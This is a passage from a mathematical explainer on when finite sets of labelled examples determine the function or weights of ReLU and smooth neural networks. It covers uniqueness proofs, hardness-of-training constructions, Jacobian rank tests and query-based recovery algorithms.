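A teacher needs to know the network to place two inputs on every piece. Someone who can only query an unknown network doesn't know where the pieces are and may miss a narrow one. But anyone who has suitable labelled examples and knows the limit on neurons can prove that only one function fits, without knowing how the examples were chosen. The argument for the clipping network used only the six labelled examples and the limit of two neurons.

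### Why smooth networks are different

With a smooth activation function such as tanh, a universal list does exist. Sarangi and colleagues study architectures of any depth with q parameters, where the output is an analytic function of the inputs and parameters. They prove that for almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs, two parameter settings that agree on those inputs agree on all inputs. We can choose the inputs knowing only the network's architecture. The outputs on those inputs determine the function but not the weights, because symmetries such as the sign reversals of tanh neurons remain.

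A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. An analytic function of one variable that is zero on an interval, however short, is zero everywhere, so it can't be a hat, which is zero on long intervals and nonzero elsewhere. An analytic function can still be zero at many separate points, as sin(x) is at every multiple of π, so the proof must also use the fact that the architecture has finitely many parameters.

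The idea is to track the pairs of parameter settings that compute different functions but that the inputs so far have not separated. Each pair has 2q numbers, so the set of these pairs has dimension at most 2q. For any such pair, the difference between the two functions is analytic and not identically zero, so it is zero only on a negligible set of inputs. A randomly chosen input therefore separates the pair with probability one. Roughly, this means each new input lowers the dimension of the remaining set by at least one. After 2q inputs only isolated pairs can be left, and one more input removes them. Sarangi and colleagues make this precise with the Finite Witness Theorem, which Tal Amir and colleagues published in 2023.

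With ReLU, this argument fails at the second step. Two different hats in the same gap agree on most of the input range. A new input outside both hats doesn't separate this pair or any of the pairs we get by moving the hats slightly, so the dimension does not drop.

*Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* had already given explicit universal lists for irreducible networks with one hidden layer of tanh or sigmoid neurons (the sigmoid is another smooth, S-shaped function). The proof limits how many zeros the difference between two networks can have. If each network has m neurons, the difference is a sum of at most 2m neurons and a constant. Along a line, multiplying out the denominators turns it into a sum of at most 2²ᵐ exponential functions, which has fewer than 2²ᵐ zeros unless it is zero everywhere. So with one input, any 2²ᵐ different numbers are enough. This means any four different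 numbers are enough for a single tanh neuron, whereas no finite list works for a single ReLU neuron.

These explicit lists become very long when the network has several inputs. For ten neurons and ten inputs, the construction requires about 7.4 billion examples, whereas the bound of 2q + 1 gives 243. Almost all lists of the shorter length work, but the theorem provides no test for the exceptions, so it is less certain that any particular list works. Sarangi and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly the best possible for a guarantee of this kind. For certain networks with sine activations, a whole region of lists with 2q − 2 examples fails, so a random list of that length has a positive probability of failing.

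All these results for smooth networks assume that we know the outputs exactly. Consider two tanh neurons that make a steep bump,

tanh(1000(x − 0.54)) − tanh(1000(x − 0.56)).

At x = 0.55 the output is very close to 2. At the inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, it is nonzero but less than 10⁻³⁴. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so at each of these inputs it rounds both terms to 1 or both to −1 and returns exactly 0. The network then looks the same at these inputs as one that outputs zero everywhere. With rounded outputs and large weights, a smooth network can therefore hide a bump between the examples almost as well as a ReLU network can.

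### Random inputs and approximate answers

For ReLU networks, we can still get a universal guarantee if we accept a small region of disagreement. Sarangi and colleagues draw the inputs independently from some probability distribution and fix a target network without using it to choose the inputs. They show that with enough inputs, it is very likely that every network of the same architecture that matches the target on all of them also matches it on most of the distribution. More precisely, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such network differs from the target on a set of inputs with probability at most ε, provided that the number of inputs is at least

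(6/ε) × [qL ln(48eL(H + 1)/ε) + ln(2/δ)].

Here q is the number of parameters, H is the number of hidden neurons and L is the number of layers, counting the output layer but not the input. The theorem assumes that the inputs and the weights are bounded, but the required number of examples doesn't depend on how large the bounds are. Observing the hidden neurons as well would reduce this number, as a later section explains.

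If a rival differs from the target on 1% of the distribution, the probability that 1,000 random inputs all miss the difference is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. There are infinitely many rivals, but on a finite list of inputs they can produce only finitely many patterns of agreement and disagreement with the target. The number of patterns grows no faster than a fixed power of the list's length, while the probability of missing a difference shrinks exponentially. With a long enough list, it is therefore unlikely that any rival will both fit all the examples and disagree with the target on a large region.

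The formula gives a large number of examples even for small networks. For the hat architecture, with one input and three hidden neurons, q is 10, L is 2 and H is 3. About 142,000 examples are then enough for 99% confidence that every matching network agrees with the target on at least 99% of the distribution. Far fewer may be enough in practice.

Agreement on 99% of inputs doesn't limit the error on the remaining 1%, so a narrow hat can remain. If every network in the class has outputs between −B and B, the root-mean-square error is at most 2B√ε, which is 0.2B when ε = 0.01. Reducing this bound to 0.02B would require ε = 0.0001 and more than a hundred times as many examples.

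The disagreement is measured on the same distribution that the examples are drawn from. Suppose the target is |x| and the inputs come from the range −100 to 100. The network 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(100 − x) − 100 agrees with |x| on the entire range, so it satisfies the guarantee with zero disagreement, but it is wrong at every input above 100. Drawing more examples from the same range would never reveal this error.

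## How is a uniqueness argument built from a few chosen examples?

The counting argument in the previous section does not cover |x₁ − x₂|, the distance between two numbers, because the two neurons that compute it share the kink line x₁ = x₂. As with |x|, no finite set of examples determines this function if the architecture has biases. Without biases, four examples are enough, as the following proof shows.

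### Four examples that force |x₁ − x₂|

The architecture has two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases:

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(u·x) + a₂ ReLU(v·x).

The two neurons have incoming weights u = (u₁, u₂) and v = (v₁, v₂). The examples are the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), each labeled 1. The function |x₁ − x₂| fits them because the two numbers in each input differ by 1.

The examples work because (2, 1) is twice (1, 0) plus (0, 1). If every neuron that affects the output is on at all three inputs, f is linear across them, so f(2, 1) = 2f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) = 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. But the label for (2, 1) is 1, so some neuron must switch on or off between the examples. The proof uses this fact several times.

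Suppose first that one neuron is dead, so the other must produce all four labels alone. Since the labels are positive, that neuron is on at every example. Fitting the other three labels then makes f(2, 1) equal 3, but the label there is 1. So both neurons are alive.

We can now rescale each neuron so that its outgoing weight is 1 or −1. This fixes each neuron's scale and leaves four unknown weights and three possible combinations of signs.

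If both outgoing weights are −1, the output is never positive, so it cannot be 1.

If the signs are mixed, we can number the neurons so that f(x) = ReLU(u·x) − ReLU(v·x). The label at (1, 0) requires u₁ = 1 + ReLU(v₁), and the label at (0, 1) requires u₂ = 1 + ReLU(v₂). Both weights of the first neuron are therefore positive, and at (2, 1) it outputs

2u₁ + u₂ = 3 + 2 ReLU(v₁) + ReLU(v₂).

At the input (2, 1), the second neuron outputs ReLU(2v₁ + v₂). This is at most 2 ReLU(v₁) + ReLU(v₂), because replacing a negative weight with zero can only raise the sum. So f(2, 1) is at least 3, which rules out mixed signs.

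That leaves f(x) = ReLU(u·x) + ReLU(v·x). Neither neuron can output more than 1 at any example, because the other neuron's output is never negative. Suppose the first neuron has no negative weight. It outputs 2u₁ + u₂ at (2, 1) and u₁ + 2u₂ at (1, 2), so u₁ and u₂ are both at most 1/2. The labels at (1, 0) and (0, 1) then require v₁ and v₂ to be at least 1/2. Neither neuron has a negative weight, so f is linear across the examples and f(2, 1) is 3 again, which contradicts the label. The same argument applies to the second neuron, so each neuron has at least one negative weight.

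Each neuron therefore has at most one positive weight. At (1, 0) the output is ReLU(u₁) + ReLU(v₁), so one of the two neurons must have a positive first weight. Similarly, one must have a positive second weight, and it has to be the other neuron. If we number the neurons so that u₁ is positive, the labels at (1, 0) and (0, 1) give u₁ = 1 and v₂ = 1. Only two unknowns remain, which we can write as u = (1, −p) and v = (−q, 1) with p and q positive. The last two examples require

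ReLU(2 − p) + ReLU(1 − 2q) = 1 at (2, 1), and

ReLU(1 − 2p) + ReLU(2 − q) = 1 at (1, 2).

In the second equation, ReLU(2 − q) cannot exceed 1, so q is at least 1. Then 1 − 2q is negative, and the first equation becomes 2 − p = 1, so p = 1. With p = 1, the second equation becomes 2 − q = 1, so q = 1.

The weights are u = (1, −1) and v = (−1, 1), and the network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂| for every input. Any other setting that fits is a reordering or rescaling of this one, so the four examples identify the parameters globally. Flipping the signs of both weight vectors doesn't give a second solution, because u and v sum to zero and the flip only swaps them.

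All four examples are needed. If we drop (1, 2), the network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − qx₁) fits the other three for any q ≥ 1/2. With q = 3, it outputs 0 at (1, 2). We later confirm the local part of the result by computing the rank of a matrix, and show how the result fails when we add a bias or a neuron.

### The recipe behind the proof

Most of the proof does not depend on the target being |x₁ − x₂|. The weights of a network with one hidden layer and one output are hard to solve for directly, because the network's formula multiplies unknown weights together and each ReLU may be on or off. Rescaling the outgoing weights to 1 or −1 removes the products. If we then assume which neurons are on at which examples, each ReLU becomes either zero or a linear expression, and the labels give linear equations. A solution counts only if, at each example, every neuron assumed to be on receives a positive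 number and every neuron assumed to be off does not.

Arora, Basu and colleagues use this procedure as a training algorithm in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016). They try every combination of signs and every way the neurons can divide the data, and minimise the error in each case subject to that case's inequalities. Each of these problems is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The best result over all cases gives the lowest training error the architecture can reach. To prove uniqueness, we need all the exact fits instead of one, so we have to go through every case and find each exact fit that satisfies its inequalities.

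We can also apply the recipe mechanically to the four examples. Ordered by angle around the origin, the inputs are (1, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 1). Without a bias, a neuron's kink line passes through the origin, so it can cut this sequence in at most one place. There are three places to cut and two choices of which side is on, which gives six on/off patterns. The neuron can also be on at all four inputs or at none, which brings the total to eight. *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Models* (2022) gives a general formula for this count, which yields six patterns for three examples in the plane and eight for four.

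With two positive signs, there are 36 ways to assign these eight possibilities to two interchangeable neurons. In 22 of them, some example has both neurons off, so its output is 0. In eight of the remaining 14, the linear equations have no solution. The other six each have exactly one solution, but five of those solutions contradict the assumptions of their own case.

One of the five shows what such a contradiction looks like. Assume that the first neuron is on at all four examples and the second only at (1, 0) and (2, 1). The equations are

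u₁ + v₁ = 1, u₂ = 1, 2u₁ + u₂ + 2v₁ + v₂ = 1 and u₁ + 2u₂ = 1,

and their only solution is u = (−1, 1) and v = (2, −2). But a neuron with weights (−1, 1) receives −1 at the input (1, 0), so it is off there, although we assumed that it was on. The actual network with these weights outputs 2 at (1, 0), not 1. Anyone who solved the equations and skipped the check would wrongly report a second solution.

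Uniqueness can fail in two ways under this method. Two cases may each have a valid solution, or the equations of a single case may leave a weight undetermined. The second happened when we dropped the example (1, 2), because any q of at least 1/2 then satisfied every condition.

### How the number of cases grows

For |x₁ − x₂|, the mechanical version has 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 sign combinations to check, or 136 if networks that differ only in the order of their neurons count as one. The hand proof is much shorter because one inequality can exclude many cases. For example, showing that f(2, 1) is at least 3 excluded all 64 mixed-sign cases.

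For m neurons, N examples and d inputs, the algorithm of Arora and colleagues takes time proportional to about 2ᵐ × Nᵈᵐ, apart from the time needed to solve each case. With the number of neurons and inputs fixed, this grows only as a power of the number of examples, but it grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In the plane without biases, N examples in different directions, all within a quarter turn as here, allow 2N possibilities per neuron. Including the factor of 2ᵐ, that makes (4N)ᵐ cases, or about 10¹⁹ for 20 examples and ten neurons. Ignoring the order of the neurons reduces this by at most a factor of 3.6 million.

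Much of the later work on exact training starts from similar lists. *A Combinatorial Perspective on the Optimization of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2022) fixes the outgoing weights in advance, which removes the factor for the signs but still leaves on the order of Nᵐᵈ cases. Boob, Dey and Lan, in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018), treat two hidden neurons whose output passes through another ReLU, so they must also divide the examples by whether this last ReLU is on. *Deep-ICE* (2025), which minimises the number of misclassified examples, also begins with an exhaustive search over combinations of hyperplanes.

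The recipe does not carry over directly to a second hidden layer. Even after we fix which neurons are on, the output contains products of weights from different layers, and rescaling cannot remove all of them, so the equations are polynomial instead of linear. Arora and colleagues describe optimal training with two or more hidden layers as substantially harder. Grillo and Montúfar's results on deep networks assume that we know the whole function, and they leave identification from a finite set of inputs for further work.

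### A shortcut that avoids the cases

For a single layer, a pair of opposite inputs can replace the case split. The blog post *Can we Recover a Neural Network Exactly?* considers a layer that computes ReLU(Wx) and whose outputs we can read directly. It collects as many inputs as the layer has input variables into an invertible matrix X, and queries the layer at X and at −X. Every weighted sum that ReLU turns to zero in one query then appears, with its sign reversed, in the other. If Y⁺ and Y⁻ are the two sets of outputs, the post gives the weights as

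W = (Y⁺ + Y⁻)X⁻¹.

The plus sign in this formula should be a minus, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. For example, with one input, one neuron with weight −1, and X = 1, the outputs are Y⁺ = ReLU(−1) = 0 and Y⁻ = ReLU(1) = 1. The original formula gives a weight of 1, while the corrected one gives (0 − 1)/1 = −1.

The corrected argument is sound. For a layer with d input variables, it shows that the same 2d inputs are enough to determine any weight matrix from the layer's outputs. This is consistent with the negative results in the previous section because the layer has no biases and no later weights that could hide or combine its neurons.

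But the shortcut does not work for a sum of neurons. For the two-neuron network above, f(x) − f(−x) = (a₁u + a₂v)·x, so subtracting the outputs at opposite inputs gives information only about the sum of the two slopes. For |x₁ − x₂| this sum is zero. For two layers with one scalar weight each, f(x) = ReLU(w₁ ReLU(w₂x)), the post again considers each possible sign of w₂ separately. Because of rescaling, the outputs can determine at most the sign of w₂ and the product w₁|w₂|. If w₁ is negative or zero, f is zero everywhere and w₂ can be anything.

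### Placing examples to force kinks

Proofs that training is computationally hard use the same kind of reasoning. They rely on data that a network can fit only if its kinks are in particular places. For networks with one input, the basic tool is three neighbouring examples that do not lie on a line. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2023) notes that any function that fits them must have a kink strictly between the outer two. At least one kink there bends upwards (the slope increases) if the third point is above the line through the first two, and downwards if it is below.

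Forcing kinks is useful only if the network has no neurons left to make extra ones. Otherwise, it could add a hat like those of Sarangi and colleagues between any two examples. There must also be enough examples. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) proves that a network with one input and m neurons can fit any labels at m + 1 different points, and always in infinitely many ways. At m + 2 points, some labels are impossible to fit. For instance, a single neuron cannot fit the labels 0, 1, 0, because its function never both rises and falls.

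Froese and Hertrich, in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023), use a shape they call a levee, which rises from 0 to 1, stays at 1 for a while and falls back to 0. Along one line, nine examples force this shape on any function with at most four kinks:

| Input | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

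The labels at −3, −2 and −1 are 0, 0 and 1, so the function must bend upward somewhere between −3 and −1. The labels at −2, −1 and 0 mean it must also bend downward somewhere between −2 and 0. By symmetry, it bends downward again between 0 and 2 and upward again between 1 and 3. The two upward bends are in separate intervals, and so are the two downward ones, so these are four different kinks. The function has no others.

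The function has no kink to the left of −3, so there it is a straight line through two points of height 0. Between −3 and −2 it can only bend upward, and any such bend would lift it above 0 at −2, where the label is 0. So the function is 0 up to −2, and for the same reason it is 0 from 2 onwards. Between −1 and 1 it can only bend downward. A function that only bends downward and has the same height at three points is flat between the outer two, so this function equals 1 from −1 to 1.

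The nine examples don't determine the two ramps. On the left, for instance, the function could climb with slope 1 from −2 to −1, or with slope 10 from −1.6 to −1.5. Each ramp's start and end points are free, which leaves four numbers to fix. Froese and Hertrich fix them by adding two examples on each ramp. The two on the left have label 1/3 at −5/3 and label 2/3 at −4/3. Both labels are strictly between 0 and 1, so both points lie on the ramp, and the line through them reaches 0 at −2 and 1 at −1. The right ramp is fixed the same way, so the 13 examples determine the function. Ten examples would also work, with two inside each of the five straight pieces.

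Even these 13 examples do not determine the weights. The levee is

ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2),

and its slopes and constants both sum to zero, so we can flip all four neurons without changing the function. For a hardness proof this does not matter, because only the function has to fit.

### Examples that allow exactly two functions

With two inputs, a levee becomes a raised strip with four parallel kink lines. The strip can cross the plane at different angles, and Froese and Hertrich arrange examples so that only a chosen list of angles is possible. They place the 13 examples on the vertical line x₁ = 0 and nine more on a vertical line slightly to either side. These examples force four kink lines that run from left to right but can still tilt somewhat. A few examples further out, with label 0, then rule out every angle that is not on the list.

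Suppose we want to allow only kink lines with slope −1 or 1. The examples on the side lines limit the slope s to the range from −1 to 1. We add examples with label 0 at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). At x₁ = 2, a levee with slope s is nonzero at heights between 2s − 2 and 2s + 2. The height 0 is outside this range only if s is at least 1 or at most −1, so s must be 1 or −1. Froese and Hertrich also have to exclude kink lines that are not parallel, which takes a longer argument about where the lines cross the side lines. In total, 33 examples leave exactly two possible functions for a network with four neurons.

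Each of the two solutions is therefore locally but not globally identifiable from these examples. If we place several such sets of examples far enough apart, the slope chosen for one set doesn't affect the choice for another. With ten sets and two possible slopes for each, exactly 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions fit all the examples among networks with 40 neurons. Checking the neighbourhood of one solution would reveal none of the other 1,023.

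Froese and Hertrich use these choices to encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, each naming three variables. The task is to set the variables so that every clause contains exactly one "yes". Each variable gets a levee whose slope is −1 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Each clause gets a levee with three possible slopes, one for each variable that could be its single "yes". For every variable in a clause, they add an example with label 1 at the point where the variable's "no" levee would cross the clause's levee for that variable. The network fits this example only if exactly one of these two levees is there, so the clause's levee has the slope for a variable exactly when that variable is "yes".

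A network with four neurons per variable and four per clause can fit every example exactly if and only if the puzzle has a solution. The puzzle is NP-complete, meaning that an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which most researchers believe no efficient method exists. Deciding whether an exact fit exists is therefore NP-hard, even with only two inputs and one output. Arora and colleagues had asked whether the running time could be polynomial in both the number of examples and the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed. The hardness result rules this out unless P = NP.

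In this construction, the functions that fit correspond one to one with the puzzle's solutions, so deciding whether exactly one function fits is at least as hard as deciding whether such a puzzle has exactly one solution. These are worst cases that Froese and Hertrich designed to be difficult, and they concern exact fits. Froese and Hertrich leave open how the number of inputs and neurons affects the difficulty when a small additive error is allowed.

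### Ramps that encode equations

Bertschinger and colleagues use a similar shape, but they deliberately leave the slope of one ramp free to represent an unknown number, whereas Froese and Hertrich fix the ramps and leave a choice of angle. Bertschinger and colleagues first considered using the weights themselves as the unknowns. But many combinations of weights compute the same function, and they knew of no easy way to normalise them, so they worked with the shape of the function instead.

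The basic shape rises from 0 to 6, stays flat and returns to 0. An example with label 3 fixes the middle of the rising ramp, while other examples fix the two flat parts next to it and the whole descending side. The rising ramp can still pivot around its middle. Its slope s is at least 3/2, and a further condition keeps it to at most 3. The shape represents the number X = s − 1, so X can be anything from 1/2 to 2.

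One unit above the middle of the ramp, the function has height 3 + s, or 4 + X. One unit below, it has height 3 − s, or 2 − X. With two inputs, each shape is a strip across the plane, and where strips cross, their heights add. To encode X + Y = Z, Bertschinger and colleagues let three strips cross and place one example where it is one unit above the middle of the ramps for X and Y and one unit below the middle for Z. The total height there is

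(4 + X) + (4 + Y) + (2 − Z) = 10 + X + Y − Z,

so the label 10 forces X + Y = Z. In the same way, an example on two strips with label 6 forces X = Y, which makes it possible to copy a number to another strip.

Multiplication requires a second output. The two outputs use the same hidden neurons, so a kink in one output is at the same place in the other, unless an outgoing weight of zero erases it. Bertschinger and colleagues arrange the examples so that the top of the ramp in the first output and the bottom of the ramp in the second are at the same kink. The first ramp has height 3 at a fixed point and reaches 6 at the shared kink. The second starts from 0 at that kink and reaches 3 at another fixed point, three units from the first. If the slopes are s and t, the two horizontal distances are 3/s and 3/t, and so

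3/s + 3/t = 3.

Substituting s = X + 1 and t = Y + 1 and simplifying gives XY = 1. Moving the shared kink makes one ramp steeper and the other shallower, which keeps XY equal to 1.

Additions and these reciprocal pairs can together encode any system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients. Training a network with two inputs and two outputs to fit its examples exactly is therefore as hard as deciding whether such a system has a solution in real numbers. Computer scientists call the class of problems of this difficulty ∃R, and most believe it is strictly harder than NP.

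Such examples can also force irrational weights. If the examples encode XY = 1 and Y + Y = X, then 2Y² = 1, and since the numbers are positive, X is √2. Every network of the given size that fits the examples must then contain a ramp with slope 1 + √2, even though all inputs and labels are rational. This cannot happen with one hidden layer and one output, because each case of the recipe has only linear equations. If the data are rational and only one solution fits, the rescaled weights are rational too.

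The difference comes from the rescaling step. A hidden neuron with two outputs has two outgoing weights, and rescaling can turn only one of them into 1 or −1. The other stays unknown and multiplies the incoming weights, so fixing which neurons are on no longer makes the equations linear. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that a case-by-case search like that of Arora and colleagues cannot work for more than one output unless NP = ∃R.

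## How many examples are needed, and how can uniqueness be checked?

The network for |x₁ − x₂| has six parameters and two hidden neurons. Rescaling each neuron so that its outgoing weight is 1 or −1 leaves four effective parameters, and four examples identified them. Fewer would not have been enough, because if no example lies on a kink, small changes to the weights don't switch any neuron on or off at any example, and each example gives one linear equation in the rescaled weights. With fewer equations than unknowns, we can always change some weights without changing the output on any example. So with one hidden layer and one output, even local identifiability requires at least as many examples as effective parameters.

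Having enough examples does not guarantee that the weights are unique. Suppose we replace (1, 2) with (3, 1), whose label is 2. The first neuron is on at (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 1). The first two inputs already fix its two weights, and (3, 1) is their sum, so it adds no new constraint. The second neuron also has two weights, but only (0, 1) is left to fix them. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues mention a general belief that parameters are identifiable when the number of examples times the number of outputs reaches the number of effective parameters. This case shows that we also have to check where the examples are.

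### The rank test

The Jacobian is a table that shows how fast each output changes when we change each parameter slightly and hold the others fixed. It has a row for every output at every example and a column for every parameter. For the network a₁ ReLU(u·x) + a₂ ReLU(v·x) with a₁ = a₂ = 1, u = (1, −1) and v = (−1, 1), the original four examples give:

| Example | a₁ | u₁ | u₂ | a₂ | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
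| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At (2, 1), for instance, the first neuron is on and outputs 1, so increasing a₁ by a small amount t raises the output by t. Increasing u₁ by t raises the output by 2t, because u₁ multiplies the input 2. The second neuron is off, so small changes to its parameters have no effect.

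The rank of a table is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Here all four rows are independent, so the rank is 4. Since there are six columns, this leaves two independent directions in which we can change the parameters without changing any output, at least to first order, and these are the two rescalings. For example, changing (a₁, u₁, u₂) in the proportions (−1, 1, −1) shrinks the outgoing weight and enlarges the incoming ones, and the first two rows give −1 + 1 = 0 and −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. Any other small change alters an output, so the solution is locally unique up to rescaling.

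Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that the same test works at any depth. If no neuron is dead, no example lies on a kink, and the rank equals the number of effective parameters, then the parameters are locally identifiable from the examples. The table needs no columns for the outgoing weights held constant to remove the rescalings. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives during training, fills in the rest with one run per output for each example.

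### Distant solutions and examples on kinks

The Jacobian describes only the area near one solution. For example, |x₁ − x₂| and |x₁ + x₂| both fit the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), all labeled 1, and the same two-neuron architecture without biases can compute either function. At each solution, every neuron is active at two inputs that point in different directions, so the Jacobian has rank 4. Both solutions therefore pass the test, but at (1, 1) the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 2. Ruling out other solutions like these requires a global argument, such as the case-by-case proof in the previous section.

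The test can also give a wrong answer if an example lies on a kink. For instance, suppose (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) have label 1, and (1, 1) has label 0. At (1, 1), both neurons of the |x₁ − x₂| network receive 0. The output then rises if we increase a weight and stays the same if we decrease it, so it has no single rate of change to enter in the table. If a program fills in the table as though both neurons were on, the rank is 4. This wrongly suggests that the solution is locally unique, because the second neuron's weights can be (−q, 1) for any q ≥ 1 and the network still fits all four examples.

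The rank test can also fail to detect a locally unique solution. If we replace (2, 1) with (−1, −1), whose label is 0, the four examples make the solution locally unique. The two zero labels require u₁ + u₂ and v₁ + v₂ to equal 0, and the other two examples fix u₁ and v₂. But the computed rank is 3 if we treat the neurons as on at their kinks and 2 if we treat them as off, both less than the full rank of 4.

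When some examples lie on kinks, fewer examples than the counting rule requires can be enough. Suppose a network without biases has three inputs and three neurons with positive outgoing weights, and none of the neurons uses the first input. The examples (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), both labeled 0, then force all three weights on the first input to be zero, because any nonzero weight would make the output positive at one of them. If the neurons' kinks are different, six more well-placed examples can fix the other six effective parameters locally, for a total of eight examples and nine effective parameters.

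If the list of examples is fixed and the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that an example lies on a kink is zero. This happens much more easily with weights chosen by hand, which are often whole numbers.

### Deeper networks and their paths

In deeper networks, the outputs depend on products of unknown weights, and Stock and Gribonval use these products as coordinates. For each path from an input or a bias to an output, they multiply the weights along the path. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one weight on each path through it and divides another by the same number, so the products don't change.

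For |x₁ − x₂|, the path products are a₁u₁ = 1, a₁u₂ = −1, a₂v₁ = −1 and a₂v₂ = 1. Each path whose neurons are all on contributes its input times its path product, and the network's output is the sum of these contributions. At (2, 1), only the first neuron is on, so the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. The same rule holds at any depth, so the outputs are linear in the path products as long as no neuron switches on or off. If there are no dead neurons, the path products and the signs of the weights determine the parameters up to rescaling.

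The disadvantage is that deep networks have many more paths than parameters. A network with ten inputs, three hidden layers of ten neurons and one output has 341 parameters, of which 311 are effective, but 11,111 path products. These products can't all vary independently, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that their possible combinations form a smooth curved surface, which here has 311 dimensions in an 11,111-dimensional space. The examples give linear equations that restrict the path products to a flat set. The parameters are locally identifiable exactly when this flat set meets the surface at the network's own path products and at no other point nearby.

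To make this checkable by computer, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues replace the surface with its tangent space, the flat space that best approximates it at the solution. They then compare the rank of the Jacobian with the number of independent equations that the examples impose on the path products, a number the rank never exceeds.

- If the Jacobian's rank equals the number of effective parameters, the parameters are locally identifiable.
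- If it is lower but equals the number of independent equations, they are not locally identifiable.
- If it is lower than both numbers, the test doesn't decide.

The undecided case arises because a flat set can touch a curved surface without crossing it. A tabletop touches a ball at one point, but it touches a cylinder lying on its side along a whole line. The tangent space is the same plane in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

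A network with one hidden layer and one output has exactly as many path products as effective parameters, so the undecided case can't occur. In deeper networks, counting the independent equations requires a table with a column for every path, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues leave open how to count them efficiently. They consider the undecided case unlikely to arise before the Jacobian reaches full rank. If an added example causes it, one can leave that example out.

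### How high the rank can go

A low rank may come from the choice of examples or from the weights. For one hidden layer, Stock and Gribonval show that if the network has no dead neurons and no two neurons share a kink, some set of at most (d + 1)(m + 1) inputs is enough for local identifiability, where d is the number of input variables and m is the number of neurons. With ten of each, that is 121 inputs for 111 effective parameters, compared with 2,200 inputs in the construction that identified the function globally.

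Stock and Gribonval left open whether some finite set also identifies the weights globally. *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* gives a finite set that identifies them for networks with one output if no two neurons share a kink and no set of neurons has slopes that sum to zero.

The functional dimension of an architecture is the highest rank its Jacobian reaches over all parameters and finite sets of inputs. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem on hidden redundancy implies that this equals the number of effective parameters if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two. In that case, the Jacobian has full rank for some weights and some finite set of inputs.

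For some weights, no number of examples can bring the rank up to the architecture's functional dimension. The architecture with two inputs, hidden layers of widths two and four, and two outputs has 28 parameters and six hidden neurons, so its functional dimension is 28 − 6 = 22. But if two neurons in the last hidden layer are always on, the freedom to mix them removes two more dimensions, so the rank cannot exceed 20. If the rank stops growing before it reaches the functional dimension, the cause may be such a symmetry, or the new inputs may keep missing the same regions.

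Whether a finite set of inputs can globally identify a deep ReLU network appears to be an open problem, although a solution may have been published elsewhere. In 2022, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues knew of only one earlier identifiability result for deep ReLU networks from a finite set of inputs, a local one by Stock and Gribonval. The two 2026 papers do not solve the global problem. Grillo and Montúfar assume that the whole function is known, and Sarangi and colleagues prove only approximate agreement for ReLU networks.

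### Choosing inputs one at a time

Someone who can query a network and choose each input based on earlier outputs can search for its kinks. In 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording published an algorithm that does this for deep ReLU networks. According to Stock and Gribonval, it recovers the architecture and the parameters up to trivial symmetries, except for a set of networks with probability zero. But Rolnick and Kording did not give the total number of queries it needs beyond the first layer.

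*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives counts of the examples needed. For a network with one hidden layer, the algorithm searches along a line through the input space for kinks, the points where the network's linear formula changes. It works out the formula near the left end of an interval and near the middle. If the two formulas differ, there is a kink between those places, and the search continues in the left half. Otherwise it continues in the right half. Twenty steps shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. Once the interval contains only one kink, its exact position is where the formulas on the two sides agree.

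The formulas on the two sides of a kink also reveal the neuron that causes it. Suppose the network computes 3x₁ + x₂ + 1 on the first side and 5x₁ − 3x₂ + 2 on the second. If the neuron is active on the second side, it contributes the difference, 2x₁ − 4x₂ + 1, which gives its incoming weights and bias up to scale. But the kink would look the same if the neuron were active on the first side instead. Earlier methods tried every combination of sides, or 1,024 combinations for ten neurons. Daniely and Granot avoid this search by adding a linear function to the reconstructed network to correct for any wrong choices. The result computes the same function as the original network everywhere but may not have the same weights.

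The number of queries is at most a constant times md + m log(1/δ). The first term is about the number of effective parameters. The second grows as δ shrinks, and δ is small if, for example, the network has very short linear pieces or kinks very far from the origin.

This is consistent with the proof that no finite number of queries can identify every ReLU network, because the algorithm assumes that no two pieces along a line have the same formula. A hat function violates this assumption because it is zero on both sides. If the search finds the formula 0 on both sides, it moves on and misses the hat. Almost all weights satisfy the assumption, but for weights very close to those of a hat, δ is tiny and the formulas on the two sides differ so little that the search needs very precise outputs.

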